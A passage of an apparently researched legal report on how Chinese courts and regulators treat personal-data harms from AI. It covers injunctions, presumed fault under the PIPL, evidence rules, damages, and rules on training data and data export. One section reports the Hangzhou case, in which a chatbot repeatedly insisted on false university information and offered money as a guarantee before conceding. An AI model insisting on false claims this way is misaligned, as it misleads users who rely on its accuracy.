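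Even a victim who knows about a violation may not have time for a lawsuit. Article 8 of the Opinions explains how courts should apply Article 997 of the Civil Code, which created an injunction against violations of personality rights. The applicant needs evidence that a violation is happening or about to happen, and that it will cause harm that is hard to repair unless it is stopped promptly. In September 2025, an SPC vice president, He Xiaorong, had already announced plans to step up enforcement of these injunctions, partly to curb online abuse and false accusations, according to MLex's *China's top court to step up injunction enforcement to protect personality rights* (2025).

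Such orders are more useful in AI cases. According to 刘, Si Yanli told reporters that AI violations are easy to commit, spread quickly and are hard to reverse, so suing afterwards often comes too late. The commentary in 新京报 argues that a judgment that takes effect in six months helps the victim far less than an order that takes effect today.

Courts can order different things from different parties. In Si's example of the fake sexual story, a court can order a user who is spreading it to stop, and order the platform and the AI provider to take necessary measures to keep the harm from growing. Orders against the companies are useful when the user is anonymous, because the victim can at least identify the companies. In a case that China Daily lists, the Beijing Internet Court held that courts can also issue an injunction after a lawsuit has begun, against a defendant who continues the infringement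 during the proceedings.

Shen Weixing told CCTV News (央视新闻) that courts should adapt protective measures to the circumstances and must not go further than necessary, which leaves platforms some room to develop. An order to block fake nude images of a named woman would meet that standard, but an order to shut down the image generator that produced them would be hard to defend if blocking was possible.

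The requirement of irreparable harm will exclude many complaints. Chen has a good case for an urgent order about her diagnosis, because no later judgment can make people forget it. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for her degree, she can use an ordinary notice instead. Someone who objects to a developer training on her blog would have an additional problem, because Article 997 covers personality *rights*, and the Civil Code protects personal information as an interest without calling it a right. A court might still grant an order if the training threatened her privacy, though this would be a less obvious use of the procedure.

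An injunction binds only the people the court addresses, so it doesn't remove copies from other platforms or from models that strangers have downloaded. Article 997 also sets no deadline for the court's decision, so an injunction's advantage over a lawsuit depends on how quickly judges act.

### Prices and other automated decisions

An app's use of personal data can harm people without revealing or inventing anything about them, for example when it charges loyal customers more than new ones. Chinese consumers complain about this practice, called *dashuju shashu* (大数据杀熟), roughly "using big data to fleece regulars". The consumer article in the Opinions applies if the price difference is unreasonable and harms the customer.

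Suppose a hotel app charges a frequent business traveller 620 yuan and a new customer 480 for the same room, booked for the same night at the same moment. An advertised discount on first bookings would probably justify the difference. China's 2021 antitrust guidelines for platforms accept temporary offers to new users as a justification when a dominant company charges different prices, and a court could apply the same reasoning. The higher price would be much harder to justify if the algorithm set it because the traveller's history showed that she never compares offers. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms forbid unreasonable price differences based on consumers' preferences and buying habits, as 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 (2026) note in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. Neither customer has grounds for complaint if the price rises for everyone because the hotel is nearly full.

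Article 24 of the PIPL already prohibited unreasonable differences in price where a handler makes automated decisions with personal information. The Opinions add that courts should treat the practice as a tort. An algorithm that sets prices without any personal information falls outside the PIPL but may still come under the consumer rule. Article 24 has no exception for consent, so the traveller's agreement to personalised offers is no defence for the hotel app. The same would apply to a sales chatbot that negotiates with each customer and quotes more to those whose messages suggest they are rich or in a hurry.

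Article 24 also requires a handler to make all its automated decisions transparent and their results fair. If it uses them to send people information or marketing, it must offer an option that doesn't rely on their personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. If a decision significantly affects someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means.

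Because of the word "solely," a lender, for example, can have an employee approve whatever the system recommends and then argue that a human made the decision. A court should be slow to accept that argument if the employee reviews 300 applications an hour and never disagrees with the system, but Article 24 doesn't specify how much human involvement is enough.

The right to an explanation under Article 24 could help some of the people whom Article 7 misses. Suppose a bank's system queries a chatbot about Chen before deciding on her loan, gets the answer that she is an embezzler, and rejects her. She can ask the bank to explain the decision. If the explanation is honest and detailed enough to mention the embezzlement claim, she has something to cite in a notice to the chatbot's provider. Article 24 gives her no such right against a client who read the same answer and made the decision himself.

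## Who must prove what, and what can a claimant obtain?

When a company unlawfully processes someone's personal information and causes harm, it must pay damages unless it proves that it was not at fault. In most other disputes over AI, the claimant must prove the defendant's fault. Either way, she must also show that the defendant used her information and that this harmed her, which is often the hardest part because the company holds the records. A claimant who wins can usually make the company stop the processing and apologize, but she seldom gets much money.

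### Ordinary fault, presumed fault and no-fault liability

Under *ordinary fault*, the general standard in Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code, a pedestrian who sues a cyclist for knocking her over must prove that the cyclist was careless. Under *presumed fault*, the law assumes carelessness and the defendant has to disprove it, as the owner of a building must when a loose tile falls on a passer-by. Under *no-fault liability*, the defendant has to pay even if it took every sensible precaution. This rule applies to the maker of a defective kettle that explodes.

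Article 3 of the Opinions makes ordinary fault the default for harm involving AI. Courts apply another standard only if a statute clearly provides for it. According to Zhao, the SPC chose this default because heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is still young. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu defends a similar default on principle, arguing that labelling an activity "high-risk" isn't enough to justify strict liability and that the fault standard allows a fuller assessment of what each party did.

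In deciding whether someone was at fault, and how seriously, judges are to consider:

- the setting in which people use the AI;
- how autonomously it operates;
- how transparent the technology and the information about it are;
- its potential risks and how widely they could spread;
- what developers and providers did to prevent infringement, and what was technically possible;
- how well the user could foresee and control the harm.

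Article 3 doesn't specify whether each factor favors the provider or counts against it. A model's opacity could help the provider, because it may not have been able to predict the failure, or hurt it, because it sold something it didn't understand. Sun Haoliang says in 法治日报 that providers of high-risk medical and financial AI owe more care than other providers, but that the standard is still ordinary fault.

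### Do AI claims now need proof of fault?

Someone suing a company over personal data does not have to prove that the company was at fault. A common summary of the Opinions is that people harmed by AI must now prove fault, and Shen Weixing came close to saying this when he told 央视新闻 that a party without fault bears no liability. That summary is a fair description of the default rule, but it does not apply to these personal data claims.

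Under Article 69 of the PIPL, a handler that infringes someone's personal information rights and causes harm must pay damages unless it proves it was not at fault. Because this article clearly provides for presumed fault, it falls within the exception in Article 3 of the Opinions, which lists the PIPL among the laws that courts must apply.

| Claim | Main legal basis | Who must prove what about fault |
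|---|---|---|
| A developer trains on someone's data without a lawful ground | PIPL | The developer must disprove fault |
| A chatbot provider trains on private conversations without consent | PIPL | The provider must disprove fault |
| A shop's algorithm uses a customer's history to overcharge him | PIPL, Article 24 | The shop must disprove fault |
| A man uses AI to pry into his neighbour's private life | Civil Code, privacy | The neighbour must prove fault |
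| A chatbot's invented crime damages someone's reputation | Civil Code, reputation | The victim must prove fault, usually by showing that the provider ignored a notice |
| A defect in a self-driving car injures a pedestrian | Product liability | The manufacturer's fault is irrelevant |

Article 69 applies only to handlers, so it doesn't cover a contractor that merely follows a client's instructions or a private person dealing with personal or family affairs.

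The summary is also too broad for claims that don't seek money. Under Article 1167 of the Civil Code, a person can demand that someone stop an infringement even if the infringer was not at fault. In the voice case, one of the companies that was not at fault still had to apologise.

It is debatable how much Article 69 helps claimants. Jiang Lihua (2022), in *无过错归责原则*, argues that reversing the burden of proving fault gives victims only weak relief, and that the law should drop the fault requirement so that trials can focus on the infringement, the harm and the causal link. Jiang has a point, since a large company can usually produce policies and audits to show that it was careful, and the victim is poorly placed to challenge them. But under no-fault liability, a claimant would still have to prove those three elements, and she would still lose if she couldn't show that the developer ever had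 her data.

### When the same facts support two claims

Privacy and personal information overlap, so both standards can apply to the same conduct. Chen, the accountant in the earlier example, could sue the chatbot's provider for revealing her bipolar disorder, either for violating her privacy under the Civil Code or for unlawfully processing her health information under the PIPL.

The provider would point to Article 1034 of the Code, under which the privacy rules apply first to private information. It could then argue that the ordinary fault standard also applies. The result would be strange, because Chen would have to prove the provider's fault in a claim about her diagnosis but not in one about her office telephone number.

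Article 1034 also provides that the rules on personal information apply where the privacy rules have no provision on a point. The Code's privacy articles don't assign the burden of proving fault, so Article 69 of the PIPL can apply. Another reason to apply it is that the PIPL is the later and more specific statute. Chen would do best to plead both claims, though she can't recover twice for the same harm.

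The chatbot's false statement that a court convicted her is a harder case. Inaccurate information can still be personal information, since the PIPL gives people a right to have errors corrected. Zhu (2026), in *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, proposes presuming fault if the infringer is a personal information handler and applying ordinary fault liability otherwise. Victims could then recast many reputation claims as PIPL claims. That would fit poorly with Article 7 of the Opinions, which calls for caution and normally makes the provider liable only after it ignores a notice.

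A court could reconcile the two by letting the provider disprove fault with evidence that it took reasonable precautions and received no notice. The provider still wouldn't be liable for every false sentence, but it would have to produce its own test results and filter settings, so Chen wouldn't have to guess what they contained.

### The Hangzhou "hallucination" case

A court in Hangzhou applied the ordinary fault standard in a chatbot case before the SPC issued the Opinions. In June 2025, a user asked a general-purpose chat app about applying to a university, and it gave wrong information about one of the university's campuses. When the user objected, the app still stated that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong. It acknowledged the error only after the user pasted in the university's official admissions information, and then suggested that the user sue at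 the Hangzhou Internet Court.

The user sued, asking for 9,999 yuan. The company replied that the model's promise was not a statement by the company, that it had taken enough care, and that the user had lost nothing.

The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed, according to Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG. It held that an AI system is not a legal person and can't act as the company's agent, so the promise didn't bind anyone. The court also classified the app as a service rather than a product, which ruled out no-fault liability. The user therefore had to show that the company had been careless, which a wrong answer alone did not prove. The company had warned users about the model's limits and used retrieval, in which the model looks up sources before it answers. The user also hadn't shown any actual loss.

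Liang describes the courts' approach as strict on illegal content and transparency but "pragmatic on accuracy". Pragmatism about accuracy makes sense for a question about a campus, which an applicant can quickly check on the university's website, but it is less comforting for someone like Chen, whose clients cannot easily check a claim about her criminal record.

The case doesn't test Article 69, because information about a campus isn't personal information. Suppose the app had told a stranger the user's exam results, which it had learned from an earlier conversation. The user could have sued under the PIPL, and the company would have had to prove it was not at fault. Its warning that answers may be inaccurate would not have helped, because the answer that caused the harm would have been accurate.

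### Getting evidence from the company

Sun writes in 法治日报 that the company holds the model's parameters, training logs and operating records, and that an ordinary claimant has little chance of proving anything without them. The evidence rules in the Opinions address this difficulty mainly by restating powers that judges already had.

A claimant who can't obtain evidence for reasons beyond her control can ask the court to collect it. If the evidence may disappear, she can ask the court to preserve it. This could be urgent if a developer deletes its crawl logs every 90 days.

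If a party controls documents or electronic data and refuses without good reason to hand them over, the court may accept the other side's account of what the evidence would show. This is an adverse inference, which the SPC's general rules on civil evidence already allowed. A commentator in 新京报 considers unequal access to evidence the biggest problem in AI disputes, but thinks the rule's value will depend on how firmly courts enforce it.

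In an interview for China National Radio's *智能汽车事故理赔举证责任如何分配* (2026), judges of the Beijing Financial Court explained how they would use these powers. In their invented case, Li's car insurance covers injuries to others up to 2 million yuan, or 4 million if the driver-assistance system was active. Zhang crashes the car while driving it with Li's permission. The insurer can't tell from the cloud data whether the system was on, and Li refuses to hand over the dashcam video. Zhang sues for the higher limit.

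The judges would require Zhang to prove the accident, the loss and the contract, and then to produce preliminary evidence that the system was active. Zhang could ask the court to order the manufacturer to produce data that only it holds. If the manufacturer refused without good reason, or its data had gaps or signs of tampering, the court would find against it on that point. But if the main obstacle to proof was Zhang's unjustified refusal to hand over the dashcam video, the claim to the higher limit would fail.

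One of the judges, Hao Di, treats sound and video from inside a car as sensitive personal information that requires separate consent, and doesn't think a customer breaches the contract by withholding it. So Li may keep the recording private, but Zhang may lose the extra cover as a result. Claimants in other AI cases could face a similar choice between revealing more about themselves and losing for lack of evidence, though the court can hear private evidence in closed session.

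When the evidence is technical, Article 17 requires courts to use lay judges, forensic experts, the parties' own expert assistants and technical investigators. *Technical investigators* work for the court, and intellectual property judges have used them for years to understand machinery and software. In a dispute over training data, an investigator could tell the judge which logs should exist, which would make it harder for a developer to hand over only the harmless ones.

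Courts will also examine the evidence claimants submit. If it is a chatbot's answer, judges are to consider how the wording of the prompt affected the answer and whether repeated tests give the same result, according to 法治日报. Courts also need to check blockchain records, because these can show that nobody changed a file after it was stored but not that the file was true when it was stored.

Si Yanli warned, according to 南方都市报, that if a party invents the facts of a case by steering a model with particular instructions or presenting its results selectively, the court is to dismiss the claim and may fine or detain the party. An honest claimant who ran 40 prompts and found her address in two of the answers should therefore submit all 40.

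### Could courts borrow the copyright rule?

The Opinions go further for copyright. At the press conference, Li Jian of the SPC's intellectual property division said that a copyright owner must produce preliminary evidence that the defendant's AI generated the content and that the content is substantially similar to the owner's work. A developer that denies infringement must then provide evidence of its training data sources, its training process and how the model operates, and may have to support this with scientific theory. According to 刘, Li's reason was that AI is complex and opaque and nobody else can get this evidence.

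The reason also applies to personal data. Neither a novelist who sues over a copied chapter nor a patient who sues over a leaked diagnosis can inspect the training set. The patient may be worse off, because the novelist can at least compare the output with the book.

A developer would reply that the drafters wrote this rule for copyright and left it out of Article 6, so they presumably didn't want it there. It could add that the copyright rule starts from a suspicious output, while someone who merely suspects that a model was trained on her blog may have no such output. The developer could also argue that if courts made developers open their records to everyone with a suspicion, they would invite thousands of speculative claims.

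The second objection is more convincing, but it only shows that claimants need some preliminary evidence before the burden shifts. On the first objection, courts have better authority than an analogy with copyright. Article 6 of the SPC's 2021 provisions on facial recognition requires a handler that relies on consent or an exemption from liability to prove the facts behind it. Those provisions have legal force, although they cover only face information. This approach also fits the normal rule in Chinese civil procedure that a party relying on an exemption must prove the facts supporting it.

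Claimants can also use the SPC's civil evidence rules, under which a party must produce documents that its opponent has a legal right to consult. Because Article 45 of the PIPL gives people the right to consult their own information, a claimant can argue that the developer must produce its records of her data. The court can order this even if the records contain trade secrets, but it can't examine those records in public.

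A court could therefore reach much the same result as in copyright cases without extending the copyright article. If a claimant produces plausible evidence that a model contains her data, the judge can order the developer to disclose the relevant records and can draw an adverse inference if the developer refuses.

### Was her CV in the training set?

In this invented example, Gao, an architect, put her CV on her own website in 2023. The CV includes her personal email address and describes a library she designed as having "six and a half honest floors". In 2026, a chatbot uses the same odd phrase about the library and gives her email address. She suspects that the developer trained its model on her CV.

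Gao has to prove that the developer processed her information. The standard in Chinese civil cases is a "high degree of probability", not certainty. The phrase is good evidence because nobody else is likely to have written it. She should turn off the chatbot's web search before testing it, or the developer will argue that the model read her site during the test. She should use neutral prompts, since an answer proves nothing if the prompt contained the phrase, and record every answer. Her website's server logs may show a visit from the developer's crawler. She can also make a formal request to consult her data and keep the developer's reply.

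Gao can take some encouragement from an older case. A man named Pang received a scam text message with details of his flight after booking through the travel site Qunar. He couldn't prove whether the site or the airline, China Eastern, had leaked the details. In 2017, the Beijing First Intermediate People's Court recognised that an individual has no means of investigating a company's internal systems. The court found it highly probable that the companies had leaked his information and ordered them to apologise. Gao's position is harder in one way, because anyone can copy a web page, whereas few parties handle a flight booking.

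If the judge finds the claimant's evidence plausible, the developer has to respond. It could produce its crawl records to show that they don't include her site. If it admits using her CV, it will rely on the exemption for public personal information and should have to prove the facts that support the exemption, such as where it found the page and why the model needed this kind of data. To rebut the presumption of fault, it could show that it masked email addresses before training and checked its sources against a list of refusals.

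Her claim could fail at several points:

- **The developer may never have visited her site.** A recruitment website might have copied the CV, and the developer might have bought that collection. It still processed her information, but it will find it easier to show that it was careful.
- **The records may no longer exist.** A court can draw an adverse inference if the developer deleted them after she complained. If it deleted them earlier under an ordinary retention policy, it isn't withholding anything, and the inference is much harder to justify.
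- **The training may have been lawful.** Gao published the CV herself so that clients could find her. Unless she had refused, or the training had a significant impact on her, Article 6 of the Opinions favours the developer. Presumed fault doesn't help her here, because it matters only if there was an infringement.
- **She may have suffered no harm.** A few more emails from strangers are a nuisance, but she will struggle to put a price on them.

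The third point is the most serious because Gao could spend a year proving that the developer used her CV, and the court could still decide that the developer was entitled to use it. Her case would be far stronger if she had written to the developer before training began and kept a copy of the message.

### Stopping the processing, apologies and money

A court can order a company to stop the unlawful processing and delete the information. In 2021, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered a safari park to delete the facial and fingerprint data of Guo Bing, a law lecturer who objected when the park switched its annual passes to facial recognition. Deleting data from a visitor database is straightforward, but an order to delete it from a trained model would run into the same technical limits as a refusal after training. A court can also issue an urgent injunction where delay would cause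 irreparable harm.

Apologies are common in Chinese personality rights cases. A court can order a private letter or a public statement, depending on how widely the harm spread. If the company refuses to apologize, the court can publish the judgment at the company's expense. Someone whom a chatbot has falsely called a criminal may value a public correction more than damages.

Article 69 of the PIPL measures damages by the individual's loss or the handler's gain. If the court can't determine either, it sets an amount according to the circumstances. Under the SPC's rules on online infringement of personal rights, that amount can be up to 500,000 yuan, and claimants can recover reasonable investigation and legal costs. Compensation for distress requires serious mental harm.

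Neither the claimant's loss nor the developer's gain is a good measure of damages for training on personal data. If a developer trained a model on 10 billion documents and earned 1 billion yuan from it, an equal share for each document, such as Gao's CV, would be 0.1 yuan. A judge would almost certainly have to set a figure instead.

Past awards vary with the commercial value of what the defendant took. Luo received 2,900 yuan after an English-learning app forced him to answer questions about himself. Guo received 1,038 yuan for his lost membership benefits and travel costs. In the voice case, Yin received 250,000 yuan from two companies, and the celebrity in the case about AI companions received 203,000. Yin sells her voice for a living and celebrities license their images, so the courts could refer to a market. Most people whose posts end up in a training set have no comparable market for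 their data.

### Public-interest suits

When a violation does a small amount of harm to each of many people, a collective claim is more suitable than individual lawsuits. Under Article 70 of the PIPL, if a handler violates the law and infringes the rights of many people, three kinds of body can sue: the procuratorates (China's public prosecutors), consumer organisations that the law specifies, and organisations that the CAC designates. Individuals can't start such a suit, but they can report a company to a procuratorate.

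In an early example, before the PIPL took effect, prosecutors in Hangzhou sued a man named Sun who had made 34,000 yuan by buying and selling more than 40,000 items of personal information online. In January 2021 the Hangzhou Internet Court ordered him to pay the whole 34,000 yuan and apologise publicly. The sum was less than one yuan per item, so few of the people affected would have sued on their own. The award took away his gain without anyone having to calculate each person's loss.

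The same approach would suit a case against a developer that trained on a leaked customer file or ignored thousands of refusals. Procuratorates also have more resources than an individual to investigate a company and pay experts. But they choose their cases. The money normally goes to public purposes rather than to the people whose data the company used, so someone who wants compensation still has to sue separately.

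### When misuse becomes a crime

Article 20 of the Opinions lists crimes that people may commit with AI, including fraud, defamation, infringing citizens' personal information and illegally obtaining data from computer systems, according to 人民网's *为创新护航 为安全划界* (2026). Article 20 creates no new offences. Under Article 2, courts should treat innovative work on AI with caution.

The main offence, under Article 253-1 of the Criminal Law, is selling or unlawfully providing personal information, or stealing or otherwise unlawfully obtaining it. The penalty is up to three years in prison, or three to seven years in especially serious cases. Companies can be fined, and the staff responsible can go to prison.

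Under a 2017 judicial interpretation, the threshold depends on the type of information. It is 50 items for location data, the content of communications, credit information and property information. It is 500 for health records, accommodation records and similar data that could affect someone's safety, and 5,000 for other personal information. Unlawful income of 5,000 yuan can also be enough.

These thresholds are very low for AI training, where a single dataset may include millions of people. The offence requires a breach of state rules on personal information, so a developer that stays within the PIPL's exemption for public information should be safe. The exemption doesn't cover a developer that knowingly buys stolen hospital records, whatever it intends to build with them. The presumption of fault in Article 69 doesn't apply in a criminal trial, so prosecutors have to prove that the defendant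 acted intentionally.

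## How do the Opinions fit with the data rules that regulators enforce?

Regulators and courts can both act on the same misuse of personal data. Regulators such as the CAC set duties in advance and can fine a company even if nobody sues, while courts decide whether one party owes another a remedy. A company that breaks a regulator's rule is more likely to lose in court, but the breach doesn't prove the claimant's whole case. A company can also lose despite complying with every rule.

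### Two routes for one complaint

Suppose Lin spends months talking to a companion chatbot about her divorce and her depression, and the provider trains its next model on the conversations without asking her. She can complain to the CAC, sue the provider, or both. The PIPL doesn't require her to complain before suing.

Under Article 65 of the PIPL, anyone can report unlawful processing, and the authority must deal with the report promptly and tell the person the result. Article 63 allows officials to question staff, copy contracts and records, and inspect premises and equipment, which are powers Lin does not have. If the officials find a violation, they can order the provider to stop and may fine it. The fine goes to the state, and only a court can order the provider to compensate Lin.

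Under Article 187 of the Civil Code, paying a fine doesn't cancel the provider's debt to Lin. If the provider can't afford both, Lin's civil claim comes first.

Complaining to the regulator first may also help her lawsuit. Chinese courts presume that facts recorded in an official document are true unless the other side disproves them, so a penalty decision stating that the provider trained on users' conversations would spare her much of the work of proving it. However, the regulator may decline to investigate or may only issue a private warning.

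How a judge in Lin's case can use a regulatory rule depends on the rule's legal rank. A civil judgment can directly cite administrative regulations, which the State Council (China's cabinet) issues. The CAC's "measures" are departmental rules, which rank lower. Like the Opinions, they can only support a judge's reasoning. Technical standards rank lower still, and most of those on personal information are only recommendations.

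### The main rules in 2026

| Rule | In force since | Main duty on personal data | Likely use in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI services | 15 August 2023 | Train on data from lawful sources; limit what the service keeps about users | Evidence of what a careful provider does |
| Network Data Security Regulations | 1 January 2025 | Manage training data securely; delete or anonymise unnecessary data that crawlers pick up | A judge can cite them directly |
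| Measures on compliance audits | 1 May 2025 | Audit at least every two years if the handler has data on more than 10 million people | The audit report can help either side |
| National standard GB/T 45652-2025 on training data | 1 November 2025 | Protect data during pre-training and fine-tuning | A reference for technical care |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | 1 January 2026 | Protect networks and data; follow the PIPL and the Civil Code | Legal basis for security duties, especially after a leak |
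| Measures on certification for exporting personal information | 1 January 2026 | Obtain certification, where the company chooses this route | Evidence on whether an export was lawful |
| Interim Measures on anthropomorphic interactive AI services | 15 July 2026 | Protect users' conversations and restrict their use for training | Evidence on consent and fault |

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. A new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and training data resources, improving ethical rules and strengthening safety supervision. Article 20 is a statement of policy, so someone like Lin cannot sue under it, although the law firm 植德律师事务所 describes the amended law as a foundation for AI governance. The higher fines matter more to companies. A network operator that neglects its security duties now faces a fine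 of 500,000 to 2 million yuan if a large amount of data leaks. The fine can reach 10 million yuan if critical infrastructure loses its main functions. For violations of personal information rights, the law refers to the penalties in other statutes, chiefly the PIPL.

The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that a company uses only for internal research. Under Article 7, a provider that trains on personal information needs consent or another ground in a statute or administrative regulation. The PIPL provides such grounds, so the measures don't rule out the exemption that Article 6 of the Opinions applies to training. Article 11 forbids providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping inputs that identify a user. Article 19 requires them to explain the sources, scale and types of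 their training data to inspectors. A regulator can therefore get information that Gao, the architect who suspected that a developer had trained on her CV, would have to go to court to obtain.

Article 24 of the Network Data Security Regulations is particularly relevant to scraping. If a company using automated collection can't avoid picking up unnecessary personal information, or information for which it lacked the required consent, it must delete or anonymise that information. If deletion or anonymisation is technically difficult, the company may only store and secure the information, as under Article 47 of the PIPL. Under Article 18, companies that use automated tools must assess the effect on the websites they visit and must not disrupt those sites. Article 19 gives generative AI providers a general duty to manage the security of their training data.

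The audit measures add a check on how large companies handle personal information. Smaller handlers must also audit themselves regularly, but the measures don't specify how often. The regulator can require a handler to hire an outside auditor if the handler's activities pose serious risks or an incident exposes the data of at least a million people. If a company ignores a problem that an audit identified, the audit could weaken its position in a later lawsuit.

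The training data standard, GB/T 45652-2025, covers how developers collect, prepare and use data for training. A companion standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. It developed from a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. That document advised companies not to collect material that others had clearly barred from collection, such as web pages that block crawlers through robots.txt and personal information whose subject has refused collection.

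Several newer documents may also matter in particular industries. In June 2026 the financial regulator issued guidance on AI in banking and insurance, with 32 measures on subjects including data governance and risk management, according to the announcement reproduced on Larry Catá Backer's blog. In its bulletin for April and May, the law firm 植德律师事务所 lists official opinions on AI agents and trial measures on ethical review of AI, the latter issued by the industry ministry and nine other bodies. A bank that uses an agent to assess borrowers could have to consider all three. China also published a draft law on preventing cybercrime for comment in January, and in June the standards committee assigned work on three more recommended cybersecurity standards.

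Most of these rules, unlike the Opinions, apply before anything goes wrong. As 解石坡 and colleagues explain, providers of recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion must file them and undergo security assessments. A provider can breach these duties without harming anyone, in which case a court would have no victim to compensate.

### Conversations with companion chatbots

The CAC published draft rules on anthropomorphic AI in December 2025 and issued the final measures with four other bodies in April 2026. The draft covered products that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, which would clearly include a chatbot that plays a user's boyfriend.

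The draft treated these conversations as unusually private. It barred providers from sharing them with third parties without the user's express consent, unless a law provided otherwise, and required providers to let users delete their chat history. It also required separate consent for training on users' interaction data or sensitive personal information, unless a statute or administrative regulation provided otherwise.

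This adds little for Lin's messages about depression, because the PIPL already requires separate consent for health information that isn't public. The draft went further by covering all interaction data, including her comments about a film, for which ordinary consent would be enough under the PIPL alone. A provider that asks for separate consent before training on any conversation would satisfy the draft, and almost certainly the final measures too.

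There are good reasons to treat companion chatbots more strictly. People tell them things they would not type into a search engine, and the product encourages this. Harmless messages are also hard to separate from sensitive ones. For example, Lin's remark about a film could reveal that she watched it in hospital.

General chatbots that some people use as companions are harder to classify. If a provider markets its chatbot for office work, but thousands of users have given it a name and talk to it every night, a regulator or court has to decide whether the service counts as anthropomorphic. A provider that offers a "girlfriend" mode or remembers users' moods would have trouble arguing that its service isn't. A provider could reduce the risk by excluding long personal conversations from training, although it would still have to process conversations to identify them.

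### Sending personal information abroad

A company exports personal information when it sends a copy abroad, or when it stores the data in China but lets an engineer in Singapore open it. This definition matters to an app that passes Chinese users' prompts to a foreign model, and to a developer that collects data in China but trains its models in another country.

Article 38 of the PIPL provides three main routes for sending personal information abroad: a security assessment by the CAC, a standard contract with the foreign recipient, or certification by an approved body. The CAC's March 2024 provisions on cross-border data set the following thresholds, based on the number of people whose information the company has exported since 1 January of the current year.

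| What the company exports | Route |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information of fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three |
| Ordinary personal information of 100,000 to just under 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information of fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal information of 1 million people or more, or sensitive personal information of 10,000 or more | Security assessment |

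Operators of critical infrastructure need a security assessment however many people's data they export. So does anyone exporting "important data", which covers data that could endanger national security or the economy. Companies don't have to count some exports, such as the customer details a foreign hotel needs for a booking.

In October 2025, the CAC and the market regulator issued measures setting detailed rules for certification, the third route for exporting personal data. A company must assess the impact of the export before it applies, and it can't split its exports into smaller batches to avoid a security assessment. A certificate lasts three years. Certification may suit a group that regularly moves data between its own offices, since the certifier can examine the group's practices as a whole. A foreign company subject to the PIPL can apply through its representative in China.

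The export thresholds make no exception for public personal information. If a developer scrapes the public profiles of 3 million people in China and sends them to a computing centre in Malaysia, its training may fall within Article 6 of the Opinions, but it still needs a security assessment for the export. Removing the names first reduces the number of people counted towards the threshold only if nobody can then identify them.

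A certificate shows that the company has an approved way of sending the data abroad, but it doesn't show that the people concerned agreed to its use in training or that the developer stayed within a reasonable scope.

In September 2025 Chinese police announced that they had penalised the fashion company Dior's Shanghai subsidiary after a leak of customer data. The subsidiary had sent customers' information to France without using any of the three routes. It hadn't properly told customers how the French head office would use their data or obtained their separate consent, and it hadn't encrypted or de-identified the data. A customer could use these findings in a lawsuit, but would still have to show that the violations affected their own information and caused them harm.

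### How large the penalties are

Article 66 of the PIPL sets two levels of penalty. For an ordinary violation, a regulator can order the company to correct its conduct, warn it, confiscate unlawful income, and suspend or shut down the app. If the company refuses to correct its conduct, the regulator can fine it up to 1 million yuan and fine the staff responsible 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each.

For a serious violation, a provincial or national regulator can impose a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. It can also suspend the business or have its licence revoked. Staff responsible for the violation face fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan and a temporary ban from senior posts. Article 66 doesn't specify whether "turnover" means turnover in China or worldwide.

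A large AI company could lose much more to a regulator than to any single user. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion yuan, 5% is 1 billion yuan, while Luo received 2,900 yuan from the English-learning app.

In July 2022 the CAC imposed its largest fine so far under these laws, 8.026 billion yuan, on the ride-hailing company Didi for violating the PIPL, the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. It also fined two Didi executives 1 million yuan each. In September 2023 it fined CNKI, which runs China's main database of academic papers, 50 million yuan. Among other violations, CNKI's apps had collected unnecessary personal information and collected some without consent. Neither case was about training a model, but a chatbot provider that keeps more personal information than it needs could face similar findings.

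Regulators more often remove products or order changes. In July 2026 the CAC reported that it had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million items of illegal information in the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI, according to 植德律师事务所. These figures cover many kinds of violation, so they don't show how many products misused personal data. But they suggest that a small developer is more likely to have its app removed from an app store than to receive a fine like Didi's.

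### Does breaking a rule prove fault?

How much a breach of a regulator's rule matters depends on the claim and on the purpose of the rule. Neither the Civil Code nor the Opinions treats a breach as automatic proof of fault.

In a claim under the PIPL, the handler already has to prove that it was not at fault. If Lin's provider ignored a duty to obtain separate consent, it can hardly argue that it took proper care, because the rule was written for its type of product.

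In an ordinary fault claim, the claimant can use a breach of the regulators' rules as evidence of fault. Courts already use the rules this way. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court decided a copyright case about an AI service that generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television character. To decide how much care the provider owed, the court looked at duties in the 2023 measures on generative AI, such as running a complaints channel and labelling generated content. The provider had not fulfilled them, and the court ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a chatbot that gives out home addresses and has no working complaints channel.

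Other breaches have little to do with the harm. Suppose a provider forgot to file its algorithm with the CAC, and its chatbot then falsely told a client that Chen, the accountant, had been convicted of embezzlement. The missing filing makes the provider look careless, but filing wouldn't have prevented the false statement. Chen would do better to show that the provider ignored her notice. If the provider had instead removed a filter listed as necessary in its own security assessment, the breach would be directly relevant.

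Proving a relevant breach doesn't prove the rest of the case. A penalty decision may establish that a company kept users' chats for too long, but a user who claims that a scammer got her number from those chats must still prove that hers were among them and that the scammer got the number from them.

### What courts have done with technical standards

The best available evidence on how courts use technical standards predates the Opinions. *Judicial Application of Technical Standards in Personal Information Protection Cases* (Zhou Siyi, Meng Yifan and Li Qian, 2025) covers 391 cases from 2020 to October 2024 that courts had classified as personal information disputes. Basic-level courts handled about 85% of them, and 71 were in Beijing. The standard that courts used most was GB/T 35273-2020, a general specification on personal information security.

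The study found that courts generally treat a standard as a reference, not as the legal basis of a judgment. In one case, a user named Xiao disputed how a Tianjin company had deleted an account. The law doesn't define deletion, so the court consulted the definition in the standard. The court said a standard couldn't directly decide the case but could help establish whether the company had handled the information properly.

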